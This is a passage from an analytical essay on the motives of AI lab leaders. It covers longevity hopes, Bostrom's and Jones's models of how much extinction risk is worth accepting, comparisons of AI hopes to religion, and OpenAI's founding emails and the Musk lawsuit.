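Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who joined Google in 2012, hopes for all three. His central idea is *longevity escape velocity*, the point at which medicine adds at least a year to people's remaining lives for every year that passes. TIME's *Ray Kurzweil* reports his estimate that science now adds about four months of life per year. According to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), he wrote in his latest book that escape velocity would come in 2030 and that the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil reinforces his optimism in tech progress* gave the date as "roughly 2032" in October 2025. Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, describes scientists as intrigued but far from convinced.

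Even four months seems too high. Life expectancy at birth in the world's longest-lived country rose by about three months a year for a century and a half, and much of that gain came from fewer children dying, which doesn't lengthen the life of a man of 78. Escape velocity would not make anyone immortal, since people would still die in accidents. Kurzweil admits this, and told NPR "I don't guarantee immortality" in an interview carried by Jefferson Public Radio (2025).

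Ray Kurzweil has arranged his life around the hope of escaping death, which is good evidence that he is sincere. In PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, he says that he takes about 80 pills a day, has cryonic freezing as a fallback, and intends to make a digital copy of himself. He made something similar from his dead father's writings, and found it "a little bit like talking to him".

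But Kurzweil is a poor example of someone who accepts a high risk. He told TIME in 2024 that we have not met any risk that would "doom humanity", and he thinks the rewards far outweigh the dangers. If his hope affects his judgment, it may do so by making the danger look small. Someone who badly wants AI to arrive in time to save them from death could build it without thinking they were taking a gamble.

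### What lab leaders have said and done

In a 2017 blog post called "The Merge", Sam Altman wrote that people had already begun to merge with machines and that superhuman AI would come unless we destroyed ourselves first. He thought a merger was probably the best outcome, because otherwise two species would compete to dominate the planet. His argument started from fatalism and was mostly about avoiding conflict, although it sounds like a belief in transcendence.

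MIT Technology Review reported in 2018 that Altman had paid $10,000 to join the waiting list of Nectome, a startup that proposed to preserve clients' brains well enough that someone might later upload their contents. The procedure would have killed the client. "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud," he told the magazine. The deposit was refundable and Altman was rich, so joining the list was a small sacrifice.

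He later put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which aims to add ten years to healthy human life, and co-founded Merge Labs, a brain-interface company that raised about $250 million in January 2026, partly from OpenAI. He evidently cares about living longer and about merging with machines, though he may also expect these companies to make money. These investments don't show that he would risk a catastrophe to prolong his own life, and adding ten healthy years might not require superintelligence.

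Dario Amodei has written mostly about extending other people's lives. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggested that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into a decade, and that this might double the human lifespan to 150. People now alive might then reach "escape velocity", where medicine extends their lives faster than they age, though he added that biology might not allow it. He has said that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. That loss could make him want faster medical progress even if he had no interest in living forever.

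This wish to save others is common in the industry. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Greg Epstein on the "Tech-God Complex"* (2024), Aza Raskin describes talk in Silicon Valley of an "invisible graveyard", meaning everyone who will die because a cure or a self-driving car came too late. In the same conversation, Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder", an accusation that leaves out the people AI might kill.

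Peter Thiel, an early backer of DeepMind, has made the strangest remarks. In June 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat commented on it. Thiel said he didn't know, and answered yes only when Douthat asked again. He then talked about transforming the natural body into an immortal one. Some people took the hesitation as a sign that he would be content to see humanity disappear, but he may reasonably have been unsure whether immortal, heavily altered people would still count as the human race. Either way, his hesitation is weak evidence about the people who run the labs, because he is an investor and does not develop AI himself.

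### The selfish arithmetic

Suppose a person has 40 years left without AI and would live another 1,000 if AI succeeded. If the risk of death from AI is *x*, building it gives them (1 − *x*) × 1,000 expected years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 96%. A person who counts only their own expected years should therefore prefer building AI to never having it, even at a very high risk of death.

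Never having AI is not the only alternative, though. Suppose that the risk is 20% today and that ten years of safety research would cut it to 5%. Building now is worth 0.80 × 1,000 = 800 years. Waiting is worth 950 years, multiplied by the person's chance of surviving the decade, so it is better for anyone whose chance exceeds about 84%. (Counting the years they live during the wait would lower this by about one point.)

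Recent US life tables give roughly these chances:

| Age now | Chance of surviving ten years | Expected years if AI comes now | Expected years if AI comes in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97% | 800 | 922 |
| 60 | 88% | 800 | 836 |
| 70 | 74% | 800 | 703 |
| 80 | 40% | 800 | 380 |

The chance falls below 84% in the early sixties for American men and in the mid-to-late sixties for women. By the same selfish reasoning, younger people should therefore want to wait, while older people should want to hurry. Kurzweil, who is 78, has a strong reason to hurry, but on these numbers Altman, 41, and Amodei, 43, should want to wait.

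The odds of surviving a delay count against the theory that lab leaders race because they are afraid of dying. A man in his early forties has about a 96% chance of surviving ten years, so he gains by waiting that long if the delay would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to below about 17%. To hurry for selfish reasons, he would have to think that ten years of research could hardly make AI any safer. He might also expect a rival to build it in the meantime, but then his main reason for hurrying is competition. Or he might hurry for the sake of elderly parents, who are less likely to survive the wait.

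The hope of a long life explains opposition to a permanent ban much better than opposition to a temporary pause. A selfish 40-year-old would lose hundreds of expected years of life under a permanent ban, even if AI carried a 50% risk of catastrophe. People with this motive might therefore support a pause in principle but oppose one in practice, because they doubt it would end.

### Bostrom's timing model

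The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given the most detailed version of this reasoning. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped persuade many people that AI could destroy humanity, so readers were surprised when *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argued that even high risks are often worth taking. Bostrom compares building AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette as others had, because about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades.

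In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If superintelligence is launched and people survive, he assumes everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, and stays there. Dividing 1 by 0.0007 gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence at once then gives people a higher life expectancy than never launching it, as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97%. If it would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

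He then allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists the delays that maximize expected years of life, including these:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
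| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays make sense only when safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety research makes no progress, people die during the wait and AI is no safer at the end of it. If research moves very fast, a short wait is enough.

These delays follow from a simple rule. Rearranging Bostrom's formula shows that people should launch once the remaining risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before AI, *m*₁ is the rate afterwards, and *r* is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. Bostrom sets the death rate before AI at 1/40, or 2.5% a year. If safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, the threshold is about 19%, so a starting risk of 20% justifies a wait of only eight months.

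But 2.5% is far too high for the next few years. With just over eight billion people in the world, it would mean about 200 million deaths a year, while the actual number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Bostrom's model gets the average lifespan right by spreading deaths evenly over time, but most people die old, so it greatly exaggerates how many would die during a short delay. Putting the real rate of about 0.75% into the same formula lowers the acceptable risk from 19% to 6% and raises the best delay from eight months to about eleven years. The best delay would be a little shorter in practice, because people grow older while they wait. Bostrom is still right that people would die because of some delays, but his case for a very short delay depends heavily on the assumption that deaths are spread evenly.

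His more elaborate models separate the time before AGI exists from a pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI arrives, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. The best policy can therefore be to hurry towards AGI and then pause for a few months or years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also tries a version in which developers test the system repeatedly, launching early if it keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing.

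This advice suits a frontier lab well because it recommends speed now and caution later. But it also requires somebody to be able to stop at the most valuable moment, when a rival may be only months behind. Bostrom acknowledges that a highly competitive environment leaves less room for such a pause.

Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or a temporary halt might become a permanent ban. In reply to critics, he has said that he would not call his focus on existing people the correct moral view, but that it could form part of a better view.

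The paper has reached at least one lab's leadership. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized it in *Import AI 445* (2026) with the heading that superintelligence could extend lives, "so we should go for it". The heading describes Bostrom's conclusion and may not be Clark's own opinion. A paper from 2026 cannot explain why anyone founded a lab years earlier, but its main ideas are older. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) had already found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

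### Jones on wealth and longer lives

Bostrom's model is mostly about years of life. The Stanford economist Charles Jones also counts money, and his results show whether longer lives or more money could justify a large risk.

In the simpler model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), each year of using advanced AI makes people 10% richer and has a 1% chance of killing everybody. Society should continue until a year of life is worth more than ten times what a person consumes in a year, because the 1% risk then outweighs the 10% growth. Americans currently value a year of life at about $250,000, judging by what they will pay to avoid small risks of death, and consume about $40,000 a year, which gives a ratio of about 6. How long society should continue therefore depends on how rich people must become before the ratio reaches 10.

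The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, doubling someone's income always adds the same amount of satisfaction. People would then have to become 55 times richer before the ratio reached 10, so society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, satisfaction has an upper limit, however rich people become. The ratio reaches 10 once people are 57% richer, which takes four and a half years and brings a total extinction risk of only 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not start at all, even when γ is 1, because it should stop at a ratio of 5 and today's ratio is already higher.

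In a second model, people decide once whether to use the AI, and face the whole risk immediately. Jones calculates the largest risk of extinction they should accept:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth cannot justify a 10% risk of extinction, but halving the death rate justifies a risk of more than 25%. Jones explains that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units". More wealth adds little to a rich person's happiness, while another century of life might add a great deal.

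This result matters for people who put the risk at 10% or 20%. If they think about money roughly as Jones's more cautious cases assume, prosperity for humanity is not a good enough reason for them to go ahead, but much longer lives could be. It would make sense for such people to talk a lot about curing disease, and they do, though such talk is also good advertising for an AI company.

Jones assumes a choice between using AI and never using it, and acknowledges that it may be better to wait until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024) added growth without AI and progress in safety to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension*. The original code contained an error. With the corrected code, published in August 2025, pausing is the best choice in some additional cases. Jones later studied how much society should spend on reducing the danger. In most of his simulations, it should spend at least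 1% of national income a year, even if people care nothing for future generations.

### What the calculation leaves out

The acceptable risk can remain high even if a life of 1,000 years is not worth 25 times as much as a life of 40. It may not be, since most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, although the flip would not reduce their expected years. If a life's value grew only with the square root of its length, 1,000 years would be worth five times as much as 40, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 96% to 80%. Someone who saw no value in living more than another 80 years would still accept any risk under 50% rather than go without AI.

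Impatience has a larger effect. If people care 3% less about each successive year, as Bostrom assumes in some of his models, distant centuries count for almost nothing, and his formula gives a limit of about 44% instead of 97%. That is still well above the risk that most AI researchers report. Neither impatience nor the declining value of extra years defeats the selfish case for AI, so the option of waiting remains the better objection.

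Concern for children strengthens the case for waiting. A ten-year-old in a rich country is almost certain to survive the next decade, so they lose almost nothing from a delay that makes AI safer. A parent who cares about the child's life as much as their own should therefore lean towards waiting too. Bostrom replies that people also love their parents and grandparents, who have less time to wait, and that the two kinds of concern may roughly cancel out. This may be true across a population, but not for a lab leader who has small children and no living parents.

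Bostrom's calculation leaves out people who do not exist yet, although they were central to his 2003 argument for accepting very long delays. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, suspects that this restriction lets Bostrom disown the conclusion when anyone objects. He also argues that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* takes the opposite view and criticizes giving possible future people so much weight that they settle every question about AI.

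Even someone who doesn't care about people a million years from now can find something missing from this reasoning. Jones notes that his model treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because either way each person has a one-in-ten chance of dying. Bostrom's simple model does the same. Hardly anybody would consider these equally bad. If 10% of people died, the survivors could bury the dead, have children and rebuild, but extinction would leave nobody to do so. The same reasoning would also justify what most people would call mass murder, killing a randomly chosen fifth of humanity to give the rest 1,000 years each, because the expected years are the same as in the 20% gamble.

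Häggström's other main objection is that the model counts wellbeing and ignores what people want. He thinks that if someone asked ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, most would answer with an obscenity rather than name even 1%. He may be right, although such an answer need not be final, since few people have considered the offer. But he argues that overriding their wishes on the grounds that they are confused would be an unattractive kind of paternalism.

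Häggström also points out that Bostrom does not mention consent. The surgery comparison fails here because a surgeon asks the patient first. An AI company that went ahead would be operating on eight billion people, many of them young and healthy, and most of them without their agreement. Häggström thinks the developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answers this kind of objection by saying that a calculation can inform a decision without determining who should make it. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it would not defend a lab leader who acted on the calculation alone.

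The comparison with surgery also supports haste less than it seems to. A healthy 30-year-old will eventually die, as everyone will, but has no fatal illness. Even when a patient has a potentially fatal condition, such as a small aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), surgeons often leave it alone and check it regularly, because the operation is currently more dangerous than the condition.

### Is it a religion?

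Scholars noticed the resemblance between hopes for AI and religion long before the current labs existed. The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western technology and Christianity developed together, and he meant this as literal history, not as a metaphor. Medieval monks came to see the practical arts as a way to recover the perfection that Adam lost in the Fall, and Noble traced that hope through later inventors to nuclear weapons, space travel, genetic engineering and AI.

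Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a closer comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He read popular books by roboticists and futurists, including Moravec and Kurzweil, alongside ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Both kinds of author are unhappy with the limits of the present world and of the human body. Both expect that a radically better world will soon replace this one and that people will enter it in new, purified bodies. Geraci also thought such promises helped win prestige and funding for research.

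Epstein goes further and calls technology the most powerful religion of our time. His *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* finds gods, prophets, a heaven and a hell in the industry, and attributes them to what the psychologist Ernest Becker called the "denial of death". His clearest example is Way of the Future, a church that the former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski registered to worship a god based on AI. Levandowski closed it in 2021, gave its remaining funds of about $172,000 to charity, and announced in 2023 that he was restarting it with a couple of thousand people.

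Epstein also interviewed Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist who regards the Christian resurrection of the dead and the coming technological *singularity* (a point at which machine intelligence transforms the world) as the same thing. Cannon runs a health supplement company. When Epstein interviewed him, he was 48, the age at which his father died of cancer. His example shows that someone can sincerely hold both beliefs and see no conflict between them, though he does not build frontier AI.

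These hopes do resemble a religion in several ways. Kurzweil promises a victory over death, a transformed body and a kind of return of the dead, all within a few decades. Hopes for AI also give some people's work a purpose larger than themselves. Developers who see their work this way may find it painful to stop, which could be what Tristan Harris's unnamed friend meant by an "ego religious" intuition.

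Much of Epstein's other evidence is weaker. He gives a lot of attention to Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from an internet forum in which a future AI punishes everyone who failed to help create it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who ran the forum, banned discussion of it, and few people seem to have changed their lives because of it. Epstein also compares checking a phone to a ritual, but Raskin, who is generally sympathetic to his argument, answers that it is a compulsion. Epstein says the industry's sacred symbols are the steep growth graph and the invisible hand of the market, and concedes that he is talking about capitalism. A definition of religion broad enough to include both AI and capitalism does little to explain why people build AI.

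Talk of gods does not always show belief. The podcast includes a clip of Mark Zuckerberg saying that people in the industry talk almost "as if they think they're creating God", but he was criticizing them. Musk's line about "summoning the demon" was a warning. Daniel Barcay, one of the hosts, suggests that technologists use these words because they lack better ones for something so powerful.

In *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley*, Newport says that a "religious fervor" suffuses the AI industry, and repeats a story from the philosopher Meghan Sullivan. At a Mass in Rome, she met a technology leader who was not Catholic but told her he wanted to stay in touch with "what humans have always cared about". Newport found this chilling. But the man went to a church to be reminded of human values, so he does not seem to worship his own product.

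The hopes also differ from most religions in ways that matter for explaining risk. They involve nothing supernatural and depend on research that could fail. Kurzweil gave dates for his claims, so anyone will be able to check in 2032 whether he was right. AI developers quite often give odds, such as 20%, that AI will kill everyone, while religious believers seldom say this of a god they expect to save them. Amodei wrote in his 2024 essay that it is dangerous to see practical technological goals in essentially religious terms. Noble's history also does not easily explain China, where the researchers Sun met were just as eager to build AGI but mostly had no Christian heritage.

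Even if these hopes exactly resembled religious ones, that would not show they are false. People told myths about flying for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane, and prayed for relief from smallpox before doctors eradicated it. As Barcay says of the industry's grand claims, "it doesn't mean that they're wrong". People also compare warnings about AI to religion, so if the resemblance refuted the hope that AI will save us, it would also refute the fear that it will kill us. Häggström quotes Amodei complaining that people who warn of doom use "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction", and Epstein compares their warnings to talk about hell.

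The comparison is more useful as a reason to look for wishful thinking. One sign would be people predicting that the event they hope for will come just before their own deaths. Kurzweil will be 84 in 2032, which fits that pattern. But in 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and found no good evidence that forecasters in general do this.

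Raskin sees a more serious danger in stories about heaven, because an infinite future good can justify anything people do to reach it. Jones's model has the same problem. When γ is 1 or less, satisfaction has no upper limit, and a society that could have infinite wealth should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this result unappealing, and it disappears if satisfaction has a ceiling. Whether a developer's hope of transcendence is dangerous in this way therefore depends less on whether it is religious than on whether they would limit the risk they take to achieve it.

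## OpenAI: rivalry, ambition and money

Altman's blog posts and investments show what he hopes AI will do, but his private emails are better evidence of why he started a company to build it. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was its largest early donor, sued it in 2024, and the case made years of emails, text messages and diary entries public. Musk's lawyers quoted the passages in which OpenAI's other founders sound greediest, and OpenAI replied with longer extracts and with emails that make Musk look eager for control. The public record therefore includes much that one side or the other would have left out.

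### The 2015 proposal

On May 25, 2015, Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In the email, one of the court exhibits collected in *OpenAI email archives*, he also suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world and the researchers would earn what they might at a startup if the project worked. Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation.

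In two sentences, Altman ruled out stopping AI development and decided that Google should not be first, without giving an argument for either. He promised to "aggressively support all regulation", so he can't have thought governments were powerless, but he did not suggest asking them to halt development.

The email is good evidence that Altman was fatalistic and distrusted Google. He wrote it before he had an AI company to defend, so his fatalism is hard to dismiss as a corporate excuse. It could still have been an excuse to start a company, since his job was to launch startups.

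A month later Altman proposed that five people should govern the project: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and himself. The five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world whenever that wasn't obvious. He wanted to give the researchers shares in Y Combinator, so that their fortunes would not depend on what they built. This was a thoughtful precaution against greed, but the plan had none against the ambition of the five. Altman was willing to share power with four richer men, so he doesn't seem to have wanted to rule alone, but he also seems to have assumed that he should be one of five people deciding for everybody.

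In the same month, according to The Obsolete Newsletter, Altman said in public that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Taken literally, this is a shameless statement of the money explanation. But it was probably at least half a joke, and it is weaker evidence than his email to Musk that June, in which he made safety "a first-class requirement" and tried to separate the researchers' pay from their results. Still, it shows that he could talk lightly about the end of the world while setting up a lab that might contribute to it.

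By the time the founders announced OpenAI in December 2015, they were concerned about ordinary business competition as well as their larger fears. Altman and Greg Brockman, who became OpenAI's president, had planned to raise $100 million. Fortune (2024) reported that Musk wanted to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. Google's AI lab, DeepMind, was apparently preparing to outbid OpenAI for its staff, as any company might do to a rival, whether or not it thought their product could end the world. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Altman's warning that DeepMind would make everyone "massive counteroffers" to try to kill OpenAI.

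Musk's distrust of DeepMind was more personal. He had invested in it to stay close to the technology, but lost any say when Google bought it, and he had just quarrelled with Larry Page over digital life. In a 2016 email, he wrote that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In another email that year, which OpenAI (2024) published, he told his co-founders that overestimating competitors was far better than underestimating them, and asked for "a high sense of urgency". Musk's fear of DeepMind became a reason to go faster, as the theory of racing predicts.

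### The fight for control in 2017

In 2017 the founders realised that they would need billions of dollars. That July Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, wrote that the lab should expand from 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain, another Google team, had about 100,000. He thought AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware and wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage".

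Apart from its subject, his memo reads like any startup's growth plan. It is evidence that OpenAI wanted money for computers, which a lab with purely altruistic motives would also have needed. Showing that a founder wanted a personal fortune would require separate evidence.

Fear of China was also a factor. On July 21 Musk forwarded a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and suggested that it might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and proposed that OpenAI remain a nonprofit until the end of the year, become a for-profit company in 2018, and later turn into a government project. He marked the date of the last step with question marks.

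The founders then spent six weeks arguing over who would own and run the company. Musk wanted to be chief executive and hold more than half the shares. By OpenAI's account, he said he did not care about the shares for himself but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. OpenAI describes his terms as a demand for absolute control, but in an email of September 13 he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected a board of about 16 people on which his influence would fall to 25%. But Altman later testified that Musk would not sign a contract committing him to give up control, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

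Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted, but on September 20 they changed their minds and emailed Musk and Altman under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one, and argued that it therefore made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself.

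They were almost as blunt with Altman. They couldn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons kept changing, and they asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and that they had not pressed Musk about control because their shares seemed good enough.

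Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who paid for other people's startup. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. According to a summary in the email archives, Altman then took ten days away to decide how much he could trust Brockman and Sutskever.

This email is the best evidence in the record that the founders' fear of concentrated power was sincere. Brockman and Sutskever wrote it privately to Musk, who had supplied most of their money, and it nearly ended the project. It includes a confession that makes them look greedy, which people seldom invent to support a pretense. They offered to give up their own shares and make themselves "easily firable" if that would keep Musk as a partner.

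The confession also supports a subtler version of the usual money explanation. The prospect of wealth kept them from thinking about the possibility of an AGI dictatorship for several weeks, though it did not make them want one. The email is also a reason to be cautious about diagnosing motives from a distance, because they had worked with Altman for almost two years and still could not tell what drove him.

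### Brockman's notes

For the lawsuit, Musk's lawyers obtained a private journal that Brockman kept on his computer. In a 2017 entry, Brockman wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and wondered whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's notes seemingly point to plan with Altman to oust Musk* quotes this passage and the question that follows, about what would take him personally to $1 billion. The judge quoted the entry in her January 2026 order sending the case to trial, according to Fortune (2026).

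In his deposition, Greg Brockman agreed that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation and said that "it definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026). This is strong evidence that he wanted money, because he was under oath and the admission hurts him. It doesn't show how much less the money mattered to him than the mission, and Brockman himself may not know.

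Brockman wrote in his notes of November 6, 2017, that he and Sutskever had concluded they wanted a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a legal duty to serve a public purpose. They did not want to tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they converted it three months later, "then it was a lie". Brockman also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him.

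Musk's lawyers presented these lines as evidence of a plot. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) replies that Musk's terms for staying required Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit, and that they refused because they did not want to deceive him. OpenAI adds that Sutskever felt they "morally should not be kicking elon out", and that they did not remove him. The longer extracts mostly support this reading. They show Brockman worrying about what he could honestly say, which someone set on deceiving Musk wouldn't bother to do in a private journal. But Brockman also foresaw that if they converted, Musk could "correctly" complain that they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI's reply does not address the passage about $1 billion.

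Musk had told Brockman that nobody would give a nonprofit the billions it needed. In a less famous passage of his notes, Brockman wrote that if they managed to raise the money, they would have "shown him that we can outperform him even at something he's great at". Brockman wanted to beat a famous man at raising money, which has nothing to do with Google, dictatorship or humanity. This is the clearest sign in his notes of a wish for personal greatness.

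Brockman also recorded a doubt about Musk, asking why Musk wasn't going to risk his personal fortune on OpenAI or give up on Mars if he really thought AGI would come first and change everything. The question is fair, since Musk had promised to cover whatever other donors didn't provide of the $1 billion and gave about $38 million. But the same doubt applies to Brockman, who admitted in his deposition that he never made the $100,000 donation he had mentioned in an email asking others for money.

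His list of options best shows how he ranked these motives. He put a for-profit with suitable controls first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and quitting to start something new third. He preferred even the nonprofit to joining Musk's car company, Tesla, where Musk was offering a billion-dollar budget. Someone who mainly wanted to be rich would probably have been more tempted by Tesla. Brockman eventually got both money and independence from Musk, but he seems to have cared more about the independence.

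### "How do we win?"

In 2017 Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise on policy and ethics. According to an April 2026 *New Yorker* passage that Alexander quotes, Hedley gave executives a presentation on how to avert a catastrophic arms race. Hedley suggested that OpenAI could build a coalition of AI labs, which would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO to make sure companies deployed the technology safely. Hedley recalled that Brockman did not understand how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors and, whatever Hedley said, kept coming back to "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

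If Hedley's memory is right, he saw someone turn away from the option of stopping, or at least from the cooperation it would require. He was in the room and gave his account under his own name, so it is much better evidence than the rumours about unnamed executives. But he was recalling events from about nine years earlier, and he worked for Amodei, who led the faction that opposed Brockman inside OpenAI and later left to found a competitor. Hedley therefore isn't neutral, though his account of Brockman may still be fair.

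Brockman's best defence is an email he wrote to Musk on January 31, 2018. He urged OpenAI to put more effort into safety because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and said it should make clear that it was not willing to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". This is nearly the opposite of what Hedley remembered. In 2026 Brockman gave a more general answer to the charge of greed, testifying that his financial interests still come second to OpenAI's mission (*Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*).

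The email deserves some suspicion, because Brockman was writing to a donor who cared about safety and was threatening to leave. He put these sentences under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool". He also planned to grow the staff from about 100 at the end of 2018 to 900 two years later, design custom chips and build a massive data center. He claimed that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in outline, within three years.

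That last claim may reconcile the two accounts. Someone who thinks his own lab is about to solve safety, and that no other lab is, will see winning as the safety plan. He could ask "How do we win?" all afternoon and still sincerely dread a catastrophe. He would also be badly placed to see the point of Hedley's coalition, which would matter most if he turned out to be wrong. (Brockman did eventually join Altman in proposing that labs agree on limits, in November 2026.)

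Musk saw the same situation as a business failure. He wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and that everyone except Google would become irrelevant without drastic action. He thought OpenAI should either expand enormously or join Tesla, and he resigned in February 2018. That December he wrote that unless OpenAI had billions of dollars a year, its chance of mattering beside DeepMind was 0%, "Not 1%". He compared OpenAI to Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, which he considered hopelessly behind his own SpaceX. He was complaining about Bezos's ego at the time, but he sounds much more like a competitor than someone afraid for humanity.

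### What the trial added

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk told the jury that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he later acknowledged that xAI, which he founded after leaving OpenAI, is a for-profit company. His objection to OpenAI therefore applies to xAI as well.

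Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI is worth nearly $30 billion and said he had invested none of his own money, according to Newsday (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked why he had not given most of it to OpenAI's charitable foundation. The question was pointed because Brockman had once written as though $1 billion was the goal. Brockman defended the stake as the product of "blood, sweat, and tears". He said the line about $1 billion was an "expression of a frustration, not a plan", in testimony quoted by *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot*.

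The size of the stake is poor evidence of what he wanted in 2017, when nobody could have expected OpenAI to be worth $852 billion. But a long halt to AI development could now wipe out much of his fortune, which gives him a strong incentive to doubt that a halt is possible or necessary, even if money was once a minor motive.

By contrast, Altman's finances suggest that money was not his main motive, though the evidence is mixed. He has no direct stake in OpenAI, only an indirect one through Y Combinator, and he testified that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million at the start. Someone who mainly wanted money would surely have taken shares in his own company. But Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) lists his stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI, including the payments company Stripe, the chip startup Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. His argument that only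 a for-profit could raise enough to develop AI safely explains why OpenAI needed investors, but not why companies he partly owns should benefit.

Power is a likelier motive for Altman than wealth, and the trial produced testimony on both sides. Altman told the jury that part of the reason for starting OpenAI was that no single person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". He recalled his co-founders asking Musk what would happen to his control if he died, and Musk answering that perhaps it should pass to his children. This account fits the 2017 emails, but it comes from Musk's opponents.

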